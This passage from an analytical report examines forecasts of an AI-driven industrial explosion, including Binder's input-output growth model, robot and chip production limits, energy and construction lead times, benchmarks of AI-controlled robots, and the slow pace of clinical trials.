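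The last factor of 2, from doubling the manual workforce, is doubtful too. One reader pointed out that manual workers already far outnumber office workers worldwide, and that many people who lost office jobs would rather live on benefits than work in a factory. If the manual workforce grew by 30% instead of doubling, the product of the factors would be about 8.

Next, robots and other machines replace the workers and make all the parts for more machines like themselves. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that with today's physical technology and abundant AI labour, the doubling time would be around a year, meaning that a year seems more likely than a month or a decade.

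In this forecast, growth accelerates as robots get cheaper to make. In the economy as a whole, costs halve after about three doublings of production, and halving the cost of a robot doubles how fast robots can multiply. If the number of robots initially doubles in a year, the first three doublings take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and the three after that take nine months. After five and a quarter years there are 512 times as many robots, and their number doubles every six or seven weeks. If this pattern continued forever, the number of robots would become infinite after six years, like the time-horizon curve that titotal criticised, so the forecast needs a ceiling.

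Davidson and Hadshar use biology to estimate an upper limit on how fast automated industry could grow. In their final stage, very small machines do the manufacturing, because small things can be built faster than large ones. Some bacteria double in hours, fruit flies in days and rats in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar give more weight to the animals because machines that rebuild an economy must be capable of complicated behaviour. But a rat eats food that other organisms have made, and it doesn't have to build mines, power lines or chip factories. Some readers raised the opposite objection, that a superintelligence could beat biological speeds because evolution never optimised for speed. The analogy shows that fast copying is physically possible, but not how fast an industrial economy could copy itself.

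For energy, at least, Binder replaces the analogy with an engineering design. In the last part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he designs a solar power system whose parts need to last one year instead of 25. It would generate the energy used to make it in about ten days, compared with about a year for today's solar panels. Counting the factories that make it, the system could double every ten days to a month. The design relies on solar cells that no one yet produces at scale. Binder also thinks that robots and chips might limit growth more than energy does, because their supply chains are longer.

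### How fast an economy can copy itself

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) uses input-output tables, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s, to calculate the doubling time for existing technology. The tables record what every industry buys from every other, and companion tables record the equipment and buildings each industry holds. The most detailed US tables cover 402 industries in 2017. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which such a system can grow if it reinvests everything it makes.

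A hypothetical economy with two industries and invented numbers shows how this works. Each machine either makes machines or generates electricity, and it can't switch once installed. A machine-maker produces two machines a year, using 10 units of electricity for each. A generator produces 20 units a year. With 50 machine-makers and 50 generators, the economy produces 1,000 units of electricity and uses all of it to make 100 new machines, so it doubles in a year.

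No other division produces as many new machines. With 60 machine-makers and 40 generators, there is only enough electricity to make 80. With 40 machine-makers and 60 generators, there is more than enough electricity, but the machine-makers can produce only 80. The calculation gives the maximum growth rate, here 100% a year, and the mix of industries that achieves it. If a tenth of the machines wear out each year, growth falls to 90%. If households take half of the new machines, growth falls to 50%, before subtracting wear.

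With hundreds of industries, the same balance becomes

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

where x lists the output of each industry, A the goods that each industry uses up per unit of output, D the goods that replace worn-out equipment, and B the equipment each industry must hold. The growth rate is g. Only one mix of industries with positive outputs satisfies the equation, and its g is the maximum.

Today's economy grows far more slowly because extra machines are useless without extra people to run them. Americans therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most investment only replaces what has worn out. Binder lets robots and computers take the workers' place and adds the cost of making them. The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives growth rates for a series of increasingly demanding assumptions, which correspond to these doubling times in years:

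| Assumptions, added one at a time | Plants keep today's hours | Plants run around the clock with normal downtime | No downtime at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| The economy must build robots and data centres | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Mining and energy need twice the equipment | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Equipment takes a month to become useful, buildings six months | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
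| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Output would double about once a year in most of the table, and adding only construction delays would still leave the doubling time below two years. Consumption has the largest effect of the factors listed. An economy that keeps today's working hours and lets people consume a normal share of its growth would take three years to double. That is still about ten times as fast as today, when physical output doubles in a "few decades" according to Binder.

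### The robot that pays for itself in six weeks

The growth calculation depends on robots being cheap compared with the workers they replace. In Binder's example, a robot costs $30,000 and replaces labour costing $30 an hour. It earns back its price after 1,000 hours, which is just under six weeks of working around the clock.

The arithmetic is right, but it counts only the price of the robot's body. It leaves out installation, repairs, tools, interest, supervision and the computers that control the robot. It also assumes that the robot never stops, works as fast as a person and costs $30,000. Unitree already sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, but Binder's technical series puts the current cost of humanoid robots in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. These are the payback times for two prices and two levels of performance, with the lower level invented for illustration:

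| Price | Works all 168 hours at human speed | Works two-thirds of the time at half human speed |
|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | 6 weeks | 18 weeks |
| $200,000 | 40 weeks | 2.3 years |

Even a 2.3-year payback period would attract many companies. But early buyers probably couldn't get robots at cost, because Binder expects investors to bid up the price of machinery. Later, when robots are plentiful, the $30 wage they save will no longer be a good measure of what their work is worth.

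How quickly a server pays for itself depends heavily on how much computation is needed to match a human brain. The technical series puts the cost of a server, including its share of a data centre, at $425,000. It assumes that matching a brain takes a quadrillion calculations a second, which would let one server replace about 130 workers. At $70,000 a year per worker, the server would pay for itself in less than three weeks. But plausible estimates for the brain span four orders of magnitude. If the requirement were a hundred times as large, a server would replace 1.3 workers and take more than four and a half years to pay for itself.

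In Binder's model, making both robots and computing ten times as expensive raises the doubling time at today's hours from 1.2 years to 2.1. He told a reader that a thousandfold increase in computing needs could slow growth considerably, though he wouldn't expect the slowdown to last long. At his central costs, robots and data centres make up about 2% of output in the fastest-growing economy, while construction and machinery together make up more than a third, so growth depends mostly on how fast ordinary heavy industry can expand.

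### Assumptions behind the yearly doubling

Binder assumes AI that can do every remote job at a competitive cost and argues that it could also operate machines. Some remote jobs, such as animation and mechanical engineering, already require spatial reasoning and predicting how objects move. People have also handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and later began using them for surgery, so machines can do skilled physical work under competent control.

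The argument is plausible for such a demanding definition of AI. But remote control has been worthwhile mainly where people couldn't be present, which doesn't show that it can be cheap or fast on a building site. Davidson and Hadshar, who also expect an industrial explosion, think physical tasks will be automated later than cognitive ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel forecast a weaker kind of AGI, which need not master every non-physical task, so anyone who combines the panel's date with Binder's growth rate has to allow for the difference.

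Binder's use of 2017 production methods is mostly cautious. Companies designed those methods around people, so they include offices, driver's cabs and payroll departments that robots wouldn't need. The methods also use expensive machinery to save labour. The growth rate that Binder's calculation gives for the US economy has more than halved since 1947, because firms have replaced workers with machines and so need more equipment for each unit of output. If robots made labour cheap again, some older methods would become the better choice. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* combines such changes and arrives at a doubling time of four to eight months, though Binder calls the combination a "grab bag" of effects with separate uncertainties.

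Delays limit how much better methods can help. If capital produces a copies of itself a year and each copy takes τ years to become useful, the growth rate g satisfies

g = a × e^(−gτ)

With a = 1 and no delay, the economy grows at a rate of 1 and doubles in about eight months. A half-year delay lengthens the doubling time to a year, and a two-year delay lengthens it to about 20 months. Doubling a would double the growth rate without a delay, but raises it by only about 40% with a two-year delay.

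The delays in the third part exclude regulatory approval and the multi-year order backlogs for turbines and transformers. Binder excludes the backlogs because they measure the length of the queue, not the time it takes to build a turbine. That is correct for an economy that has already expanded its turbine factories. During the expansion, when everyone wants turbines at once, the backlog may be what limits the pace of growth.

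The assumption that output will be reinvested is harder to defend as a forecast. One reader asked who would buy all these products. Another answered that factories can grow by supplying other factories, and that rival states in an arms race can absorb any amount of output. Binder adds that countries and companies that consumed their output would fall behind those that reinvested it. Such competition is possible, but a calculation of maximum growth doesn't measure how likely it is. Binder estimates that reinvesting half of output would still allow a doubling every 20 months.

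The weakest assumption seems to be that supply chains can expand without people and without imports. Binder models a closed economy, so American industry would have to make everything it now buys abroad. The tables also average over many products. Equipment data exist for only about 70 groups of industries, and each of the 398 industries in the technical version is given the figure for its group. The tables would therefore hardly reflect a product that is a tiny share of output but essential to everything else and very slow to expand.

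Readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion* raised this worry about advanced chips, which need a complicated industry with long lead times. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital required and that a larger industry can make up for long lead times. He added that he hadn't investigated the question in detail and that a bottleneck could be hidden inside a larger sector.

Two checks give the method some support. In 1945 Leontief used his tables to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and his figure came within a couple of percentage points. Binder's calculation also gives similar results for most of 18 rich countries. But Leontief was forecasting an economy much like the one he had measured, whereas in Binder's fastest-growing economy machinery rises from 1% of output to 17%. And all 18 countries run on human labour, so we can't use them to test what happens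 without it. A reader who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), thought the analysis showed that an industrial explosion was possible but revealed very little about how likely it was.

### Why electricity takes four years to double

The yearly doubling applies only to an economy that already has the right mix of industries, and today's economy makes too few machines. In the invented economy with two industries, suppose that only 10 of the 100 machines make machines and the other 90 generate electricity:

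| Time | Machine-makers | Generators |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 90 |
| After 1 year | 30 | 90 |
| After 2 years | 90 | 90 |
| After 3 years | 180 | 180 |
| After 4 years | 360 | 360 |

For the first two years, the best plan is to use every new machine to make more machines, so generating capacity stays the same. Capacity then doubles in the third year and every year after that.

The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* applies the same logic to 71 US industries. An imaginary planner chooses the fastest growth path while holding people's consumption at today's level. In the model, machinery and metals output doubles within months. Utilities grow the slowest of the important industries because they are already large and need a lot of equipment. Binder treats them as the best single indicator of the size of the economy. Their output doubles in 2.4 years if all plants run around the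 clock and in 4.3 years if they keep today's hours.

Those figures assume that a new power plant works as soon as someone pays for it. With a half-year delay and half of output saved, the first doubling takes 4.3 years even with plants running around the clock, and the second takes another 2.3 years. With a one-year delay and 30% of output saved, the first doubling takes almost seven years. Saving more than about 70% doesn't shorten these times further, because the industries that make capital goods can't expand any faster.

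On Binder's central path, if AGI arrived in 2030, electricity output would double by about 2034 and double again by about 2036. Output would grow by 19% a year during the first doubling and 41% a year during the second. Economists often call growth above 30% a year "explosive", so even AGI would not produce explosive growth in electricity for several years. The number of robots would rise from near zero to about 20 million in the first four years.

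This path also conflicts with the first stage in Davidson and Hadshar's account. A tenfold rise in output takes more than three doublings, and three doublings of electricity take five to eight years in Binder's model. Human workers directed by AI couldn't produce ten times as much before then unless they used far less electricity per product.

The modeled transition may be too fast, because the model assumes a planner with perfect foresight, who makes no bad investments, and automation that already works in every industry. It could also be too slow, since companies may build robots and power plants before AGI arrives, which would shorten the transition. How much of this early building has happened, and how fast factories and power plants are actually growing, has to be measured.

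### Growth limited by the hardest tasks

Many growth economists reach much lower forecasts because, when tasks complement one another, the scarcest one limits total output. The same principle limits AI research. In an earlier model, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) emphasised that such bottlenecks could restrain the effect of automation, but allowed for explosive growth if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth will accelerate only after automation has removed the vast majority of these "weak links".

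Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, put numbers on the argument. Suppose AI could perform tasks that account for a share s of GDP without any limit on quantity. If nothing else changes, GDP is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. They take cognitive work to be about a third of GDP and σ to be 0.3. Unlimited cognitive work then raises GDP by less than 20%. The result depends heavily on σ. At 0.5 the gain is 50%, and at 0.75 GDP more than triples.

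"If nothing else changes" is a strong condition, because it means everyone who lost a cognitive job stays idle. Cognitive work is half of all paid labour in this example. If all those people moved to the remaining jobs and did them equally well, the workforce there would double, and the same equations would give a gain of about 48%. That figure still excludes robots, which are the focus of Binder's calculation.

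To forecast growth over time, Jones and Tonetti also model how new ideas improve machines, and fit the model to American history. They find that at least 87% of productivity growth in private business between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if automation had stopped spreading to new tasks in 1950. With a σ of 0.1, the figure falls to 57%. They measure which tasks were automated by asking ChatGPT, an approach they call "heroic".

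If AI continues the pattern seen across private business, economic growth rises only to 2.5% a year by 2075, and average income in 2060 is 13% higher than on the old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) cites a version in which growth in the fast case reaches 13% in 2040. It predicts at least 30% by then because it expects automation to come sooner than in the scenarios Jones considers.

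The two sides agree on more than their forecasts suggest. Jones and Tonetti accept that growth explodes if machines can do everything, and Binder's calculation requires machines that can do everything in physical production. The two sides disagree about how soon AI will automate the last tasks. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, also traces the dispute largely to weak links. Jones and Tonetti infer the pace from the past, when machines took over tasks gradually. If AI that can do all cognitive work arrives within a few years, history is a poor guide to what follows, but their model can't show whether it will arrive.

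Binder replies that a few stubborn tasks would not matter for long. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of labour. By then, he thinks, someone would probably have automated the last task too. Tadepalli's formula supports the twentyfold figure, because its ceiling in this case is at least that high. But the freed workers must be able to learn the remaining jobs, which is doubtful if the jobs involve repairing the machines that make advanced chips. At one doubling a year, production would grow twentyfold in a little over four years.

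Binder and the economists also measure different things. He counts physical output and doesn't try to convert it into GDP, while they forecast GDP, which includes childcare, medicine and other services. If automated goods are 20% of spending and their output doubles in a year while everything else grows by 2%, GDP grows by about 22%. If the goods become so cheap that they fall to 5% of spending, GDP grows by only about 7% with the same doubling. Economists use the term cost disease for this shift in spending towards whatever is hardest to automate. Binder accepts that it would happen, but it wouldn't stop factories from multiplying, and military power depends on how much those factories can build.

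Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarises the journal version of Jones's essay as a case that AI will have small effects on total growth in the medium term. The effects could be small even if robots and machinery grew very fast during those years, because both would start from a small share of the economy.

### Slow adoption, scarce resources and regulation

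New technologies often take decades to spread. Binder responds that slow adoption would only delay the explosion, and that a few years hardly matter when AGI might arrive in 2030 or in 2050. But they do matter for forecasting what happens after AGI, because a five-year delay would be longer than the first doubling of electricity. Binder also compares AI workers to skilled labourers joining the economy, and notes that people adopted generative AI faster than the personal computer. The comparison suits software better than robots, which have to be built rather than copied instantly.

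Mineral depletion seems a weaker objection. Mining is only about 1% of output, so even large cost increases would slow growth little. Copper is among the harder cases, because nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, and an economy twice the size would need about twice as much. Miners would have to dig lower-grade ore, and the technical series estimates that a fivefold expansion of the economy would double the equipment needed for each tonne. Aluminium could replace copper in most electrical uses. Across all metals, depletion would reduce the growth rate of 0.79 a year by about 0.02.

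Energy is the more serious limit. Building an economy four times the size of today's would use up most of the remaining oil. Coal would last longer, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. Switching to electricity from solar panels and batteries reduces the maximum growth rate from 0.79 to 0.45 per year, which raises the doubling time from under eleven months to about a year and a half. Nuclear power would allow only slightly faster growth. The solar figure assumes four hours of battery storage. A reader objected that this is far too little for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed, so a solar-powered economy would probably grow more slowly than he estimated.

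Binder expects regulation to slow the build-out but not prevent it, because an automated economy "could be built almost anywhere" and would make its owners enormously rich. A state that banned the robots would lose the profits to its neighbour, and China might go ahead even if the United States held back. This is a good argument against expecting every government to refuse forever, but it is less convincing for the first decade, when robot factories would still depend on existing supply chains. If only a few countries can make the most advanced chips and the equipment to produce them, those countries could delay everyone else's build-out by restricting exports.

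## Observed limits on factories, robots, chips and power

In Damon Binder's model, an automated economy doubles about once a year after a slower transition. No such economy exists to observe yet. A build-out would start from the current growth of robot makers, chip companies and electricity suppliers, and the time they need to open new plants would slow it.

### Robot production today

Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate world output for five kinds of robot:

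| Type | Output in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 98 months |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 42 months |

The average doubling time, with each type of robot weighted equally, is about three years. Without robotic arms, an old and slow-growing product, it is just under two years. Humanoids are growing fastest, but their makers started from almost nothing, and most buyers want them for research or publicity, since the robots can do little useful work. Denain and Rivière put more trust in the quadruped trend because customers already use those robots for inspection and security.

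With today's supply of precision gear units, Denain and Rivière estimate that the world could make at most about 500,000 humanoids a year, some 30 times current output. A 30-fold rise takes log₂(30), or about 4.9, doublings:

| Doubling time | Time to grow 30-fold |
|---|---|
| 3 years (average of all five types) | 15 years |
| 1 year (Binder's automated economy) | 5 years |
| 10 months (quadrupeds) | 4 years |
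| 6 months (humanoids) | 2.5 years |

Overall robot production is therefore growing much more slowly than the industrial-explosion models assume. But fifteen years is a poor forecast for humanoids, because the average combines them with welding arms and vacuum cleaners, and humanoids barely existed as a product in 2022.

The fast growth of the humanoid robot industry isn't evidence for a yearly doubling of all industry either. A small industry can grow very fast by drawing steel, electricity and workers from the much larger economy around it, but Binder's figure is for the whole industrial system, which has to produce its own inputs.

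### What wartime demand did to production

If robots suddenly became able to do most manual work, demand would surge. To estimate the effect, Denain and Rivière looked at earlier surges and compared how much production grew each year before and after them. The last column divides the second figure by the first:

| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25x | 2.8x | 2.2 |
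| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57x | 4.47x | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32x | 1.91x | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0x | 4.65x | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11x | 1.32x | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0x | 1.7x | 1.7 |

They take 1.4 to 2.2 as the range for the most comparable cases, leaving out the highest and lowest ratios. Synthetic rubber grew fastest, but the United States was creating that industry from almost nothing, and it still took four years. Drone makers started in small workshops without conventional factories and passed two million drones a year, yet their growth rate rose by only a fifth.

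Applying the range to current trends gives doubling times of 5 to 8 months for quadrupeds and 10 to 16 months for mature products such as arms and drones. A wartime effort could bring established robot types close to one doubling a year. Robot companies can't order car companies to change what they make, as governments at war could when they needed tanks. However, a machine that could replace most manual workers would be worth far more to its buyers than anything in the table.

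### Factories and gear units

Output can't rise much above its existing trend until the first new factories open. Chinese companies usually need 10 to 12 months to build a factory but can do it in 6 to 9. Tesla's Shanghai plant produced its first trial cars eight months after construction began. In most Western countries a new plant takes at least two years, though converting an existing car plant can take as little as six months.

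Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 110 million square feet of factory space, equal to roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. They base this on RoboFab, the American company Agility's factory, assuming it will reach 60% of its target of 10,000 robots a year. RoboFab now makes 150 to 500 a year, so its output would have to rise 12- to 40-fold in the same space, though car plants do achieve that much output per square foot. The estimate of 40,000 to 120,000 factory workers is less well supported, because scaling up RoboFab's planned staffing to the same area gives nearly 800,000 workers.

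The supply of parts is the next constraint. Each large joint of a humanoid needs a reducer, a gear unit that turns a motor's fast but weak rotation into slow, strong movement. The design that Denain and Rivière costed has six planetary and four cycloidal reducers, along with smaller ones of a third type. Each year the world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers, enough of each type for about 500,000 of these robots.

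That ceiling is too high in one respect, because it assumes that robot makers buy the entire world supply, leaving none for other machines. More dexterous hands would lower it further. Tesla's current humanoid has about 50 actuators (motorised joints) in each hand, and if such designs tripled the number of reducers per robot, the ceiling would fall to about 170,000.

But the supply of reducers can grow. Making them requires micrometre tolerances, rather than the nanometre tolerances of chipmaking, and no clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 even without a surge in demand, and think a surge could raise it 10- to 30-fold. Torque sensors and precision position sensors would then limit humanoid production, since current supply is enough for about 1.25 million humanoids a year. Cameras and batteries are already plentiful.

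Denain and Rivière consider factories and parts together and suppose that demand surges at the end of 2027. On that assumption, a production rate of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 seems clearly achievable to them, 5 to 10 million plausible, and more than 15 million possible only if things go unusually well. The middle range roughly agrees with Binder's path, in which the world has about 20 million robots four years after AGI. But Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary people run the factories, and they leave out robots that build robots, so their estimate covers the start of an industrial explosion but not its later pace.

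Trade policy could slow automation further. China has the fastest builders and the cheapest suppliers. In July 2026, the United States moved to ban future sales of Chinese-made robots on security grounds, according to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*. A ban would leave American buyers dependent on plants that take more than twice as long to build.

### Lead times for data centres, chips and electricity

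Building the computers that run AI takes longer than building a robot factory, and supplying them with electricity takes longer still. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives the times for data centres. Those for new power plants come from an earlier projection, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*

| Project | Time needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
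| Large AI computing cluster | 1–2 years | xAI's Colossus, with over 100,000 chips, took 122 days |
| Data centre of more than 1 gigawatt | 1–3 years | Meta's Hyperion is expected to take 4–5 years |
| New gas or solar supply | 3–5 years | – |
| Power station of more than 3 gigawatts | About 5 years | The most recent US plants |

Advanced chip plants are similarly slow to build. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC began building its first Arizona plant in 2021 and started volume production there at the end of 2024. A finished power plant may also have to wait for a grid connection. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that US power projects completed in 2023 had typically applied for their connection almost five years earlier. Gas turbines have multi-year order backlogs, which Binder left out of his calculation.

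These delays are much longer than the six months that Binder's first set of estimates allows for buildings. In the formula g = a × e^(−gτ), an economy that would double in eight months without delays takes 2.3 years to double if new capital needs four years to become useful. A determined government could shorten the waits for permits and the queues that account for much of the observed time. Companies can also order power plants early, but someone has to pay for that capacity before knowing whether AI will be good enough to use it.

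### The 2024 projection of AI training, checked against what companies built

Epoch AI's 2024 projection asked whether the computing power used to train the largest AI models could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. It concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by then, 10,000 times as large as the one behind GPT-4. For each possible constraint, it estimated the largest run that the constraint would allow in 2030:

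| Constraint | Largest training run, in operations |
|---|---|
| Electricity at a single site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Electricity across linked US sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays within the computation | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The last constraint is that a model has to process its data in sequential steps, each of which takes some minimum time. Epoch expected electricity to run short first, then chips.

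Construction has so far kept up with the 2024 projection. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, which tracks the industry up to November 2026, reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. Combined with the projection's 20% annual increase in the length of training runs, this gives 3.9-fold growth a year, almost exactly the assumed rate. The slowdown that Epoch predicted from longer lead times had not appeared in these records by June 2026.

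The supply of chips also looks sufficient. The projection allowed for 100 million chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100 in a training run of 9 × 10²⁹ operations, so a run of 2 × 10²⁹ would need about 22 million. The chip company Broadcom alone shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, it would ship 22 million in less than three years, though no AI company would put all of them into one training run.

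The largest training runs cannot outgrow the supply of AI chips indefinitely. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the largest training run grows fourfold a year while that total grows 2.5-fold, the run's share of the total rises by 60% a year. This can continue for a while, because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. But after four years, the share would be more than six times as large.

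The electricity projection is harder to check. It started from 3 gigawatts of AI data centres in North America at the end of 2023 and had the United States reaching about 30 gigawatts by 2030, with growth of 47% a year. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* later put the US total at about 5 gigawatts, which is consistent with the early part of that projection.

Chip sales point to faster growth in demand for power. Chips do about 28% more computation per watt each year, so if the computing power sold grows 2.5-fold in a year, the electricity that new chips need almost doubles. Suppliers will have to add power much faster than Epoch AI projected, or chip sales will have to slow. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* still judges continued growth feasible but lists shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons for a slowdown.

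According to Murphy and colleagues, the median expert on the LEAP panel forecast that AI would use 7% of US electricity in 2030, up from about 1%, and 12% in 2040. The share would therefore double about every two years until 2030, but at the pace forecast for the 2030s, the next doubling would take around thirteen years. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the panel's forecast of 92 gigawatts for the largest data centres in 2030 lies within the International Energy Agency's range of 62 to 108. These forecasts suggest that few of the experts expected industry to double every year in the 2030s.

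### What AI-controlled robots can do

A faster supply of robots matters only if the robots can do useful work. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, February 2026) reviewed autonomous robots task by task. Robots were already delivering food, moving goods around warehouses and inspecting remote equipment. They also did simple handling work where companies could design the surroundings for them. For instance, Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads boxes from containers with over 99% reliability. Furniture assembly was still at an early research stage.

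Rivière and Denain regard transfer, the ability to cope with new objects and places, as the main obstacle. A robot trained to open one particular lock may not be able to open another. The "Humanoid Olympic Games", household challenges that the roboticist Benjie Holson set in September 2025, illustrate the difference between a first success and reliable work. Holson thought then that home robots were 15 years away, but Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* reports that robots beat the test within months. However, the robots of one successful company, Physical Intelligence, averaged only about 52% reliability on the tasks, even though the company had collected training data for each one.

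Car factories have more predictable surroundings. In November 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced a new Google DeepMind model for controlling robots. In a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany, an Apptronik humanoid picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them. One AI model kept track of the work while another moved the arms and hands. The robot succeeded in 96% of attempts.

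The trial shows that a humanoid can do a real factory job, but not that it can do so profitably. The Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技, in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), notes that Google didn't disclose how long the trial lasted, how many attempts the robot made or how fast the line ran. A 4% failure rate is at least four times that of the best warehouse robots. If it applied to each bracket separately, all ten brackets in a container would be right only about two-thirds of the time.

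Progress on other tasks was fast but uneven. *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), from another Chinese outlet, 智东西, reports that success rates rose from the previous model's 0 to 93% for closing a toolbox, from 29 to 75% for taking down a hanging cup, and from 0 to 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan.

General-purpose language models can now control robots. In *Butter-Bench* (2025), they gave a small wheeled robot high-level commands, such as to drive to a point on a map. The best model scored 40%, compared with 95% for people. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested a harder skill, controlling a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each model practised each of ten tasks five times, kept only its notes and code, and then attempted the task in ten new scenes.

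The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, and the runner-up, Claude Fable 5.2, in 43. Every model walked the robot to its goal every time, and most usually played the right melody on a toy piano. But in 90 attempts across all models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no laundry stayed in the washing machine. The models had much more trouble handling soft and slippery objects than working out what to do.

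How well a language model can operate a robot also depends on how the two are connected. Anthropic found in 2026 that language models mostly failed when they had to control the robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller already trained to move the robot.

Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many benchmarks into one index, which measures the odds that a system outscores an older reference model. The leading system's odds rose more than ninefold in the three months to November 2026, compared with 2.4-fold in the preceding year. But two language models accounted for most of the recent increase, within eight days. Models designed for robots stayed on the slower trend.

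On the hardest real-robot tasks in the index, the top language model finished only one in ten, taking about 30 minutes and $115 of computing per completed task. Playground calculates that another year at the recent pace would raise this to nine in ten, at three minutes and $12 each. Even then, the robot would be cheaper than a worker paid $30 an hour only if the worker took more than 24 minutes per task, not counting the cost of the robot itself.

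Speed affects how many robots the economy needs. Rivière and Denain found that robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people but can work about 20 hours a day. A robot running every day does 14 to 47 hours of human work a week, so it replaces between a third of a full-time worker and slightly more than one. Rivière notes in Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers* that eliminating 7 million jobs would take a lot of robots. By this calculation, the number is 6 to 20 million, or 12 to 40 years of production at the rate reducer supply currently allows.

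Forecasters expect steady progress in robots' mobility and price. The median LEAP expert predicted that autonomous vehicles would provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips by 2030. That forecast concerns navigation, the most mature robotic skill, so it doesn't indicate when robots will be able to run a factory. Metaculus forecasters gave a 74% chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn new tasks from video would be commercially available for under $20,000 before 2030. That price is below the $30,000 in Binder's example, but such a robot might still be too slow or unreliable to replace a worker.

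### Research that depends on physical experiments

In most sciences, faster thinking doesn't make experiments run faster. Human cells in culture divide about once a day, so an experiment that follows ten generations takes about ten days, and a study of ageing in mice lasts two to three years. Robots can help with routine laboratory jobs such as pipetting liquids, which was included in the tests of Gemini Robotics 2.5. They can run more experiments at once and work through the night, but they don't make cells divide or mice age any faster.

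Clinical trials are slower. According to the US Food and Drug Administration, the first phase, which tests safety in a small group, typically takes several months. The second typically takes up to two years, and the third, which tests whether the drug works in a large group, takes one to four years. Regulators then need time to review the results. Greater intelligence cannot shorten a trial that measures five-year survival to less than five years unless researchers find an earlier sign that reliably predicts survival.

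AI has mainly shortened the work that comes before the trials. It can predict the shape of many proteins in minutes, which used to take months or years of laboratory work. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target for a lung-disease drug and design a molecule, and had a candidate ready for preclinical testing in about 18 months. In 2025 it published results from one of its trials in people, which treated 71 patients for 12 weeks. The drug still needed larger trials.

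The serial limit on AI research applies here as well. Suppose a drug takes four years to discover and eight to test and approve. If AI made discovery instantaneous, the total would fall from twelve years to eight, making the process only 1.5 times as fast. AI could do more by choosing better candidates. About one in ten drugs that enter clinical trials reaches patients, so doubling that share would yield twice as many drugs from the same number of trials, though none would arrive sooner.

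The length of a trial depends on funding and organisation as well as biology. Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine two days after scientists published the virus's genome, and US regulators authorised it eleven months later. Testing and preparation filled almost all of those months, but they usually take far longer. They went faster because governments paid for factories in advance, companies overlapped the trial phases, and infections were so common that results came quickly. Similar urgency could speed up other trials, but it would still take years to find out whether a treatment for a slow disease worked.

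LEAP experts disagree widely about how much AI will change drug development. Murphy and colleagues asked what share of the sales revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040 would come from drugs discovered with AI methods introduced after 2022. A quarter of the experts expected more than half, and another quarter expected less than 10%. If trials and approval still take eight years, a drug approved in 2040 must enter trials by 2032, so that share depends on how good AI becomes at drug discovery in the next six years.

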